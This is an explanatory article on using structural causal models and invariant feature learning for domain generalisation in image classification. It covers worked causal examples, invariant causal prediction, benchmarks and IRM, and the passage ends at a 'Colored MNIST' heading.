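# Structural causal models in domain generalisation for images: what they add to invariant feature learning, and how far they make models interpretable

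## Domain shift, invariant features and causal models

Domain generalisation is the task of training a model on data from one or more sources so that it predicts well on data from a source not used in training. Each source is a domain with its own distribution of images and labels. For example, photographs form one domain and pencil sketches another. Image classifiers often lose much of their accuracy when the domain changes. The usual explanation is that they rely on features that accompanied the object in the training images but are absent from the new ones.

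The textbook example of domain shift is a cow in an unfamiliar setting. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the labels included "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

Because a few photographs are weak evidence, the same work measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The classifier was trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of other images from those locations and 41% of images from nine new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%.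 The rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, so scenery outside the box cannot be the whole problem. *WildIng* (2026) pairs this dataset with images from the Serengeti to study shifts between continents.

*Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), defines a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Training data come from $K$ such distributions, and the aim is to learn a function $f$ with low error on a new one. Blanchard and colleagues posed the problem in 2011 for blood tests, where each patient is a domain. An expert labels the cells in some patients' samples, and a classifier must then label the cells in a new patient's sample.

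Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, contrast domain generalisation with domain adaptation. In adaptation, some data from the target domain, often unlabelled, are available during training, and the method fits the classifier to them. This fitting has to be repeated for every new patient. In the cow example, adaptation would use unlabelled beach photographs during training, while generalisation would have to work without them.

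The standard baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training. It pools the $n$ training examples from all domains and picks the function with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong predictions. With enough data, a low average loss carries over to new examples from the same distribution. But the formula does not distinguish the cow from the grass. If most training cows stand on grass and most other animals do not, using the grass lowers the average loss.

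ERM is still hard to beat. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, fine-tuned a network on pooled photo collections and tested it on a collection they had held out. It averaged 72.0%, against 68.6% for the best earlier method designed for the purpose and 72.1% for their own new one. (The earlier methods worked on fixed features while pooled training could adjust the whole network, which accounts for some of the difference.)

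### Matching feature distributions

In its basic statistical form, invariant feature learning adds a penalty to empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The network has two parts: a feature extractor $\Phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which takes those numbers as input. Both are trained together to keep the classification loss low and the distribution of $\Phi(X)$ similar across the training domains. The reasoning is that features that do not vary across the known domains should also be reliable in an unknown one.

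There are two common ways to measure "similar". The first uses a kernel, a function that scores how alike two points are. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the formula for the resulting distance, the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(u)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(v)] \,\big\rVert^2$$

where $u$ and $v$ are features from two domains. The map $\phi$, which comes with the kernel, sends each feature vector into a much larger space. With a suitable kernel, the average position of a domain's points in that space encodes the domain's whole distribution. Muandet and colleagues extend the idea to any number of domains by taking the variance of these average positions, and they prove that it is zero exactly when all the distributions are equal. Their algorithm shrinks the variance while trying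 to preserve what the input reveals about the label.

The second way is adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict an image's domain from its features, while the feature extractor learns features that make this prediction fail. Training can alternate between the two networks, or reverse the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the extractor, so that a single step updates both.

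Either penalty can be applied to the features of all classes together or to each class separately. When the domains contain different proportions of each class, matching all classes together pushes together distributions that should differ. Matching each class separately avoids this but can still select the wrong feature, as *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) shows with a small example.

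Each input consists of two numbers, $x_1 = x_c + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$. The label is 1 when $x_c$ is at least zero. The offset $\alpha$ is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 0 in the test domain. In the first training domain, $x_c$ runs from 1 to 3 for class 1 and from −2 to 0 for class 0. In the second, it runs from 0 to 2 for class 1 and from −3 to −1 for class 0. With the offsets added, $x_1$ runs from 2 to 4 for class 1 and from −1 to 1 for class 0 in both training domains. Within each class, $x_1$ therefore matches perfectly across the training domains, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training example correctly.

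The test domain has no offset and class 1 runs from 0 to 2, so the same cut misclassifies three quarters of class 1 and accuracy drops to 62.5%. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $x_c$ and predicts the class correctly in all three domains, but the matching penalty still penalises it because $x_c$ has different distributions in the two training domains.

Zhou and colleagues note that in domain adaptation, theory links the error on the target domain to the distance between source and target. In domain generalisation, they add, a method can only reduce the distances among the source domains, and that alone does not guarantee anything about an unseen domain.

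### Seeing, setting and stable mechanisms

A structural causal model (SCM) describes how data are generated. It has one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are all independent of each other. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

This example uses three yes-or-no facts about a photograph: whether it was taken on a farm ($Z$), whether it shows grass ($G$) and whether it shows a cow ($C$).

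$$Z := N_Z, \qquad G := f_G(Z, N_G), \qquad C := f_C(Z, N_C)$$

The graph is $G \leftarrow Z \rightarrow C$, where $G$ is grass, $Z$ is whether the photograph comes from a farm, and $C$ is a cow. Suppose half of the photographs come from farms. Grass appears in 90% of farm photographs and 10% of the others, and a cow in 80% of farm photographs and 10% of the others. Among photographs with grass, 90% are from farms, so the chance of a cow is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Without grass it is 0.17. Grass predicts cows well, although neither affects the other, because the farm is a confounder, a common cause of both.

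Laying turf in front of every camera would be an intervention, written $do(G=1)$. It replaces the equation for $G$ with the constant 1, which removes the arrow from $Z$ to $G$ and leaves the other two equations unchanged. Because turf does not attract cows, the chance of a cow is then the same as in the whole collection, $P(C=1 \mid do(G=1)) = 0.45$. The chance of a cow given that an image shows grass is higher, $P(C=1 \mid G=1) = 0.73$. Correlations between grass and cows are not enough to calculate the probability under the intervention.

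*Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) defines an intervention broadly enough to include fixing a variable at a constant, replacing it with a new random variable, or giving it a different function with different causes. A change of domain can therefore be treated as an intervention. If the cameras move to a dry coast where grass appears in 10% of photographs, on farms and off them, only $f_G$ changes. The chance of a cow given grass falls from 0.73 to 0.45, so a predictor that used the grass no longer works. One that used the farm still does, because the chance of a cow given a farm stays at 0.8.

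The general rule follows from the way an SCM splits up the joint distribution, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_D) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $x_i$. An intervention on some of the variables changes their factors and leaves all the rest as they were, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) sets out.

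Causal approaches to domain generalisation rest on the hope that real changes of domain alter only a few causal mechanisms, so that a classifier built on the others will still work. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) traces the expectation that mechanisms stay the same under changing conditions back to the economist Haavelmo in 1943. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) states it as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which the process that generates the data consists of separate modules that neither influence nor carry information about one another.

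The usual example is altitude and temperature at weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, and the joint distribution of the two is quite different in a mountainous country and a flat one. But air cools with height in much the same way in both, so the distribution of temperature given altitude is nearly constant. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out that comparing only the joint distributions would miss this. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes that independent mechanisms do not imply independent variables. Grass and cows, for example, are correlated across the original collection of farm and non-farm photographs, even though changing the equation for one does not change the equation for the other.

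Causal models are much harder to apply to images than to weather records, because weather stations measure variables such as altitude and temperature directly, while a photograph records only pixel values and doesn't label the cow or the grass. Lv, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, write the image as $X := f(S, U, V_1)$ and the label as $Y := h(S, V_2)$. $S$ holds the causal factors (such as the shape of a handwritten digit), $U$ holds the non-causal ones (such as the handwriting style), and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are noise. If $S$ were known, a classifier could use it and ignore $U$. Neither is observed, so every method in this family has to find a proxy for $S$, either with a penalty such as invariant risk minimisation, which favours features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain, or by assuming that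 particular visual attributes are stable.

### Benchmarks and protocols

Four image benchmarks recur in this literature. They test rather different kinds of shift.

Li and colleagues built PACS, a benchmark of 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) and four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They chose these domains because older benchmarks contained only photographs and had become too easy. On average, training on the other domains instead of the test domain lowered accuracy by 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS, the older photo-only benchmark.

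Venkateswara and colleagues created Office-Home for domain adaptation. It has around 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 categories, across four domains: art, clipart, product pictures and real-world photographs. Some categories have as few as 15 images in the art domain.

Digits is a group of five datasets of the numerals 0 to 9: MNIST and USPS (handwriting), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs), SYN (synthetic digits) and MNIST-M (MNIST digits with colour patterns mixed in). The datasets differ in font, stroke colour and background, but the task is the same.

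CIFAR-10-C is a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) defined 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, in four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital). They discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to declare it. They allow ordinary augmentation and other distortions, so researchers can still train on many transformations that resemble the test corruptions.

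Two protocols determine which domains the model trains on. In the leave-one-domain-out protocol, it trains on all domains but one and is tested on the one left out, for example training on art, cartoons and sketches and testing on photographs. This is repeated with each domain held out, and the results are usually averaged, though researchers with a causal outlook often prefer the worst result. In the single-domain protocol, the model trains on one domain and is tested on the others, for example training on MNIST and testing on the other digit datasets, or training on clean CIFAR-10 and testing on CIFAR-10-C. Penalties that compare training domains can't be used when there is only one, so single-domain methods mostly rely on altering the training images.

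Results depend heavily on the choice of protocol. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one method on PACS under both protocols, using ResNet-18 each time. The method averages 87.7% when it trains on three domains and 71.8% when it trains on one.

Researchers must also choose which training run and settings to report. Zhou and colleagues list three ways to do this: holding back part of the training data, holding back one whole training domain, or using a sample from the test domain. The last uses information that domain generalisation is supposed to do without, and can distort the result.

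A recent method by Tao and colleagues uses a structural causal model with separate branches for colour, texture and shape. Its stated advantages are higher accuracy in new domains and interpretability, meaning that a person can see which attributes of the image led to a decision. These are the two advantages that causal methods for images most need to establish. The benchmarks can test accuracy, provided the causal method and ERM use the same network, image transformations and procedure for choosing settings. Interpretability requires that the branch labelled "shape" carry shape and little else, and that the classifier's output depend on that branch in the way the explanation indicates. A model could have the highest accuracy on all four benchmarks without meeting either requirement.

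## How a causal graph predicts which features stay reliable

In the farm example, the chance of a cow given a farm stayed at 0.8 when the cameras moved, because the move changed only the equation for grass. The same reasoning works for any label and any number of causes. Write the label's equation as

$$Y := h(\mathrm{pa}_Y, N_Y)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_Y$ stands for all the direct causes of $Y$ and $N_Y$ is noise. An intervention on other variables replaces their equations and leaves $h$ and the distribution of $N_Y$ alone. The noise also stays independent of the direct causes: in a graph without cycles, those causes come from equations upstream of $Y$, and $N_Y$ enters none of them. So once the direct causes take a value $p$, the label is $h(p, N_Y)$, a fixed function of noise with a fixed distribution. The distribution of the label given its direct causes is therefore the same in every domain.

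The argument fails if the new domain changes the label's equation, for example because its annotators follow a different rule. It also fails if a hidden variable affects both the label and its causes, or if the predictor leaves out a direct cause. Suppose $Y := C_1 + C_2 + N$ and $C_2 := kC_1 + M$, where $N$ and $M$ are noise. The best prediction from $C_1$ alone has slope $1 + k$, which changes whenever $k$ does, even though the direct effect of $C_1$ on $Y$ is constant.

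### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this argument into a way of finding causes. If the full set of direct causes gives the same prediction rule in every environment (their word for a domain), then a set of variables whose prediction rule varies cannot be that full set. In its linear form, the method assumes that some set $S^*$ of variables satisfies, in every environment $e$,

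$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \perp X^e_{S^*}$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". The coefficients $\gamma$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same in every environment, and $\gamma$ is non-zero only for variables in $S^*$. The variables $X^e$ may have any distribution. The direct causes of $Y$ meet this assumption in a linear SCM if the environments come from interventions on variables other than $Y$ and no hidden variable confounds $Y$ with its causes. The user does not need to know which variables the interventions affected.

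The procedure goes through every subset of the measured variables. For each one it fits a regression and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors agree across environments. It then outputs the variables that all the surviving subsets have in common. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the output $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

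If the test does not reject $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the remaining sets, so any element common to all of them is also in $S^*$.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments in yeast. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies much more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. The difference between the two datasets is no longer significant once the activity of another gene, YPL273W, is taken into account, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

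The guarantee limits false causes, but the method can still miss real ones. With only one environment, it identifies no causes (unless a test gives a wrong result), because nothing can vary. In linear models with Gaussian noise, it recovers all the direct causes if, for example, the data include a separate intervention on every variable except the label. The method needs a list of measured variables to test, which photographs do not provide, so image methods have adopted its principle without following its procedure.

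### When the causes are not the best predictors

Direct causes give a stable prediction, but an effect of the label can make the prediction more accurate. Let $C$ be a cause of the label and $E$ an effect of it:

$$Y = C + N, \qquad E = gY + M$$

$C$, $N$ and $M$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $g$ depends on the domain. For instance, $Y$ could be the severity of a disease, $C$ a past exposure and $E$ the brightness of a patch on a scan, with $g$ set by the scanner.

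All the training data have $g = 1$. A predictor that uses only the cause outputs $C$. Its error is $N$, so its mean squared error is 1 in every domain. A predictor that uses both variables can do better. In training, $E - C = N + M$, the sum of two equally large noises, so the best estimate of $N$ is half of that sum. The predictor is therefore $\hat Y = C + (E - C)/2 = (C + E)/2$. In a domain with a different $g$, its squared error is

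$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat Y)^2\big] = \frac{(1-g)^2 + (2-g)^2 + 1}{4} = \frac{g^2 - 3g + 3}{2}$$

| $g$ in the test domain | Error using $C$ | Error using $C$ and $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| about 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The causal predictor has the lower error only when $g$ falls below about 0.38 or rises above about 2.62, so halving $g$ is not enough. If $g$ could take any value, the causal predictor would have the lowest worst-case error, because any weight on $E$ lets the error grow without limit. Whether to drop $E$ therefore depends on how large a shift the user expects, which the graph does not specify.

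If $g$ never changes, using both $C$ and $E$ gives better predictions in every environment, and the rule for predicting $Y$ from both is just as invariant as the rule for predicting it from $C$ alone. Invariant causal prediction would still return only $C$ (given environments in which the distribution of $C$ varies), because it returns only the variables common to every set that passes its test. It therefore identifies causes of $Y$, which may not be all the features worth using. The method is also cautious. If only $g$ differs between environments, $Y = C + N$ has the same distribution in all of them, so the empty set passes the test and the method returns no variables.

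Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, found a related drawback in text classification. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute $Z$ if changing $Z$, with all else fixed, would never change the prediction. One of their examples is predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful, without relying on whether the review is positive. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review that really is more helpful, and an invariant predictor has to ignore this extra detail even if it is useful in every domain. They prove that the best invariant predictor does not, in general, have the lowest worst-case error, though it does under some further conditions, chiefly that the link between attribute and label is purely spurious.

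A hidden confounder can make even a true cause unreliable. Suppose $Y := C + H$ and $C := kH + M$, where $H$ is unobserved and both $H$ and $M$ have variance 1. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $C$ is $1 + k/(k^2+1)$, which is 1.5 when $k = 1$ and 1 when $k = 0$. The effect of $C$ on $Y$ is the same in both cases, but when $k = 1$, $C$ also carries information about $H$. Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for some such cases. It requires $Y - X\gamma$ to have the same distribution in every environment but allows $Y - X\gamma$ to depend on $X$. This works if the environments change $X$ but not $H$. However, the search becomes much harder because ordinary regression no longer finds $\gamma$.

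Selection can create a correlation between a label and an attribute that have no common cause, if both affect whether an example enters the dataset. Veitch and colleagues describe a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, then genre predicts rating within the collection. A photo library that rejects most pictures of cows away from pasture would link cows to grass in the same way.

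### Three graphs for a labelled image

To apply this to images, one has to decide how the label and the image came about. The literature gives three main answers.

In the anticausal graph, the class produces the image ($Y \to X$). For example, someone decides to write a 7 and then makes the strokes, or a disease changes the appearance of a lung. The image contains effects of the label and no causes, so a classifier restricted to causes would have no features to use. The useful features are effects whose mechanism does not shift, such as the strokes people make for a given digit. Even with these features, the probability of a class given an image changes if the class becomes more or less common.

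In the causal graph ($X \to Y$), the whole image is the cause of the label, because an annotator looks at the image and then labels it. The distribution of the label given the image stays the same as long as annotators apply the same rule. Ordinary training can still fail, because if every training cow stands on grass, the data do not show how an annotator would label a cow on a beach.

The third graph places a latent object behind both the image and the label. In the version by Mahajan and colleagues, a true class produces an object, and the object and the domain together produce the image. People then assign the label from the object's causal features. This combines the other two views, because the class produces the image and a person labels what it shows. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) uses a simpler version that separates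 causal from non-causal factors, as the equations of Lv and colleagues do. The paper traces this split to Tenenbaum and Freeman's 1996 model of style and content. The two kinds of factor may be correlated, and the correlation may differ between domains.

Under this model, a classifier is optimal in a new domain if it has the lowest possible loss on the training domain and gives the same output for any two images with the same causal factors. The theorem also assumes that different causal factors almost always produce different images, and that every causal factor in the new domain occurred in training. The last assumption is hard to meet in a benchmark like PACS, where a cartoon elephant may have proportions that no photographed elephant has. A classifier trained on photographs could then ignore style completely and still fail.

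A causal graph provides a list of statistical constraints that the causal features must satisfy, but it doesn't reveal which features are causal. Mahajan and colleagues prove that several different choices of causal features can produce exactly the same data, even when the data identify the objects and include interventions on the domain.

### Choosing the penalty from the graph

These constraints are the clearest thing an SCM adds to distribution matching. Distribution matching alone does not determine whether to compare features overall or within each class. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) derive this choice from the graph.

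An attribute $A$, such as colour, background or lighting, may affect the image without causing the label $Y$. The causal features $X_c$ do cause the label. The relation between such an attribute and $Y$ can change from one domain to another, while the distribution of $Y$ given $X_c$ stays fixed. A predictor that violates any independence constraint satisfied by $X_c$ will have a higher loss in some possible domain than in others. The correct constraint depends on why the attribute and the label are correlated.

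In the Waterbirds dataset, the label largely determines the attribute, which is the background. The images are birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A perfect detector of waterbird shape therefore responds far more often on water than on land. A constraint that requires features to have the same distribution on both backgrounds would penalise this detector, even though shape is the right feature to use. Among waterbirds, the detector responds equally often on both backgrounds, so the correct constraint is independence given the class, $X_c \perp A \mid Y$.

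A hidden common cause can reverse this. For example, suppose some doctors diagnose a disease in every patient and use an old scanner that makes grainy images, while others use a modern scanner and diagnose the disease only when they see a lesion. Half of the patients have a lesion, and half see each kind of doctor, regardless of whether they have a lesion. Lesions are then equally common in grainy and clean images overall, but among images labelled "diseased", they appear in all the clean ones and only half of the grainy ones. A penalty applied within each class would count against the lesion detector, and the correct constraint is unconditional independence, $X_c \perp A$.

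In the graph, the label is a common effect of the lesion and the doctor, and fixing a common effect makes its causes dependent. If the arrow instead runs from the label to the causal features, the label is no longer a common effect and the correct constraint changes back. The table gives Kaur and colleagues' results for both directions.

| Relation between attribute and label | Example | Constraint if the features cause the label | Constraint if the label causes the features |
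|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rotation chosen regardless of the digit | Either | Either |
| The label causes the attribute | Background chosen to suit the bird | $X_c \perp A \mid Y$ | $X_c \perp A \mid Y$ |
| A hidden common cause | Doctor affects both scanner and diagnosis | $X_c \perp A$ | $X_c \perp A \mid Y$ |
| Selection | Library rejects cows away from pasture | $X_c \perp A \mid Y$ | $X_c \perp A \mid Y$ |

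No single constraint holds in every row of the third column. Kaur and colleagues conclude that any method with one fixed independence penalty must fail on some dataset, which would help explain why methods that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another. But this conclusion depends on the direction of the arrow, because independence given the class is correct in all four rows of the last column. The choice between the two penalties therefore matters most when annotators choose the label by looking at the image or the object, and something hidden affects both their labels and the image's appearance.

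The causal features themselves may also have a different distribution in each domain, for instance because each domain contains different objects. The constraints then hold only within a domain, so the penalty must compare images from the same domain and, where the table requires it, the same class. If the domain is the only recorded attribute, no such comparison is possible and none of the constraints is valid. Class-by-class matching failed for this reason in the two-number example.

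### Tests of the choice

The most direct test on images uses small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories. Kaur and colleagues arranged the training data so that lighting was strongly correlated with category, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.95 in the two training domains and none in the test domain. The label causes the attribute here, and the domains contain different toys, so the correct penalty compares images within the same class and domain. They trained the same network with four penalties on lighting:

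| Features must be independent of lighting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each domain | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and domain | 85.4% |

The order fits the theory, and the gap between the last two rows comes from a detail of the data that only someone who knew how the domains arose would take into account. On a digit dataset whose domains draw on the same images, the extra condition made little difference (69.7% against 70.4%), again as expected. As the weight of the penalty increased, accuracy hardly changed with the correct penalty but eventually fell below 40% with the penalty applied only within domains.

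ERM scored 65.5% on the same task, so even the worst of the four penalties improved on it by about 7 points. All four used lighting labels, which ERM and the other standard methods did not have. Some of the 20-point lead over ERM therefore comes from extra information about the images, and comparing the four penalties with each other better measures what the graph contributes. Every method was also tuned on data from the test domain.

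Waterbirds allows a fairer comparison with other methods, because all of them received the background labels. The adaptive method of Kaur and colleagues reached 84.5% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, against 66.0% for ERM and 78.5% for the best competitor. An existing method that matches features within each class scored 77.0%, even though in theory it imposes the same constraint on this dataset as the adaptive method. At least part of the 7.5-point difference between these two methods must come from how they apply the penalty.

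Neither dataset tests the row of the table where the correct penalty depends on the direction of the arrow, because the image experiments cover only attributes that are caused by the label or unrelated to it. Kaur and colleagues tested hidden common causes on synthetic data with two input numbers, and the plain penalty did better, as predicted. The penalty within classes did better on the synthetic data for the other two kinds of correlation.

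The evidence from text is more realistic. Veitch and colleagues derived much the same rule and fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. In one task, the label was whether the product was clothing. The product type affects what people write, so the correct penalty was the one applied within classes. The plain penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. In another task, the label was whether a review was helpful, which readers had judged from its text. The researchers created confounding by making the threshold for "helpful" depend on the review's star rating, and the plain penalty gave the best accuracy under domain shift.

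A classifier can satisfy the right independence constraint without ignoring the attribute. Veitch and colleagues point out that independence is a property of whole distributions, while counterfactual invariance concerns each example. Their experiments suggested that enforcing independence brings a classifier much closer to counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) later showed that counterfactual invariance implies conditional independence, but that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a predictor is to counterfactual invariance. A classifier that passes an independence test for colour could still change its answer when someone recolours an image.

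The user also has to supply the graph. A statistical test can show whether an attribute is related to the label. But according to Kaur and colleagues, data cannot in general show whether the reason is causation, a common cause or selection, so the user has to know how the dataset was produced. This is often feasible for Waterbirds or hospital scans. It is harder for PACS, which records only the domain, so it is unclear whether art, cartoons and photographs of horses differ because of style, which horses people choose to depict, or both.

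Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the graph from the data. They consider three candidate graphs, each with its own constraint on the features $\Phi(X)$, the label $Y$ and the domain $D$: $\Phi(X) \perp D \mid Y$, $Y \perp D \mid \Phi(X)$ and $\Phi(X) \perp D$. They reason that a network can satisfy the correct constraint and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one. During training, the method measures how badly the features violate each constraint and gives more weight to the one they violate least. It recovered the true graph on synthetic data and on data simulated from known networks of variables. It is guaranteed to do so only if the true graph is one of the three and the training domains differ in enough ways to tell them apart. The true graph for PACS is unknown, so high accuracy there cannot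 confirm that the method picked the right one.

### Invariance with a hidden confounder

All the penalties so far look for features that have a stable relation to the label. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, argue that such features may not exist when a hidden variable $U$ affects both the image and the label. They propose to assume less, namely that the label has a stable distribution given the image *and* $U$. The prediction in domain $s$ then splits into two parts:

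$$P^s(y \mid x) = \sum_u P^s(u \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, u)$$

The first factor, which they call abduction, infers the hidden variable $U$ from the input and may change between domains. The second, deduction, predicts the label from the input and the hidden variable, and stays fixed. Their running example is a panel of people who answer moral questions, where $U$ is a person's values. Suppose 90% of consequentialists and 20% of deontologists would approve of a risky drug trial. In a panel of 80% consequentialists and 20% deontologists, 76% of the answers are approvals. If the proportions are reversed, 34% are. The best prediction of the approval rate falls by more than half, even though each person would give the same answer in either panel.

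The training data determine the sum of the two factors but not each factor, since many pairs give the same sum. The method therefore searches through pairs that fit the training data, rather than trying to find the true one, and prepares the classifier for the worst domain that these pairs allow.

The tool for this is the representation transplant. Let $w = \Phi(x)$ be the feature vector from a network whose weights no longer change. The method assumes that simple linear readouts of $w$ give both factors: a matrix $R_s$, different for each domain, for the abduction part, and a shared matrix $Q$ for the deduction part. It then looks for a matrix $L$ with $R_s^\top L = I$ for every domain and $Q^\top L = 0$. The transplant from domain $s$ to domain $s'$ is

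$$T_{s \to s'}(w) = w + L\,(R_s^\top - R_{s'}^\top)\,w$$

Multiplying the new vector by $R_{s'}^\top$ gives $R_{s'}^\top w + R_s^\top w - R_{s'}^\top w = R_s^\top w$, so it leads to the same conclusion about $U$ in domain $s'$ as the old vector did in domain $s$. Multiplying it by $Q^\top$ gives $Q^\top w$, so the deduction part is also unchanged, and the correct prediction is the same for both vectors.

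Training alternates between an adversary and a classifier. The adversary picks matrices that fit the training domains and uses transplants to build an imaginary test domain on which the current classifier does badly. The classifier then retrains to minimise its worst loss over all the imaginary domains built so far, and training ends when that loss stops changing. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the resulting classifier has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all the domains that the assumptions permit. One assumption is that every transplanted vector matches some image that could occur in the other domain. The method can encourage this among the training domains, but nobody can check it for the unseen domain.

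Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's most striking result is on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label in the training domains but the correlation is reversed in the test domain. Their method scored 76.0%, while ERM and 13 other methods scored about 10%. None of the methods used test data to choose settings. Results on real images were mixed. The method averaged 69.3% on Office-Home, against 66.5% for ERM and 68.7% for the best other method, but on PACS it scored slightly below ERM (84.6% against 85.5%). The scores for the other methods come from the published tables of DomainBed, a shared test suite, rather than new runs, so differences in pretraining or software could account for the gaps on Office-Home and PACS.

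They suggest that PACS breaks their central assumption, because drawing style may affect not only which pictures occur but also how people classify them. Colored MNIST fits the assumption by construction, because colour can go into the part that varies and shape into the part that stays fixed.

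## Learning invariance from several training domains

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of measured variables, which photographs do not come with, so a network has to learn its features from pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method of the same name, IRM, that searches for a representation of the image on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain.

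IRM needs a domain label for each image, and datasets often lose this information. The digits in MNIST, for example, came from different writers working under different conditions. They were shuffled so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers, but this also removed the evidence of which features are stable across writers.

### One classifier for every domain

In a small example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

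$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2$$

$N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance 10 in the first training domain and 20 in the second, while $N_2$ always has variance 1. These are the best linear weights for predicting $Y$:

| Features used | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on $X_1$ stays the same across domains. Feature matching would reject $X_1$ because its variance doubles. The usual form of invariant causal prediction would reject it too, because the spread of the prediction errors changes. IRM ignores both changes because it compares only the best prediction rules. A rule that uses no features is also constant, so the method must require low error as well as invariance.

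Let $\Phi$ be the feature extractor, $w$ the classifier on top of it and $R^e$ the average loss in domain $e$. The ideal objective has two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

The outer level minimises the loss over all domains, as in ordinary training. The inner level allows a representation only if the same classifier on top of it minimises the loss in each domain separately. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means that images with the same features have the same average label in every domain where those features occur. The features may still be common in one domain and rare in another.

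This problem is hard to solve, because checking a single representation means finding the best classifier for it in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1. The first term is the ERM loss. The gradient in the second term is nonzero when multiplying all the predictions in domain $e$ by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss there. In that case the fixed classifier is not optimal in that domain, and the penalty is positive. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

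### Colored MNIST

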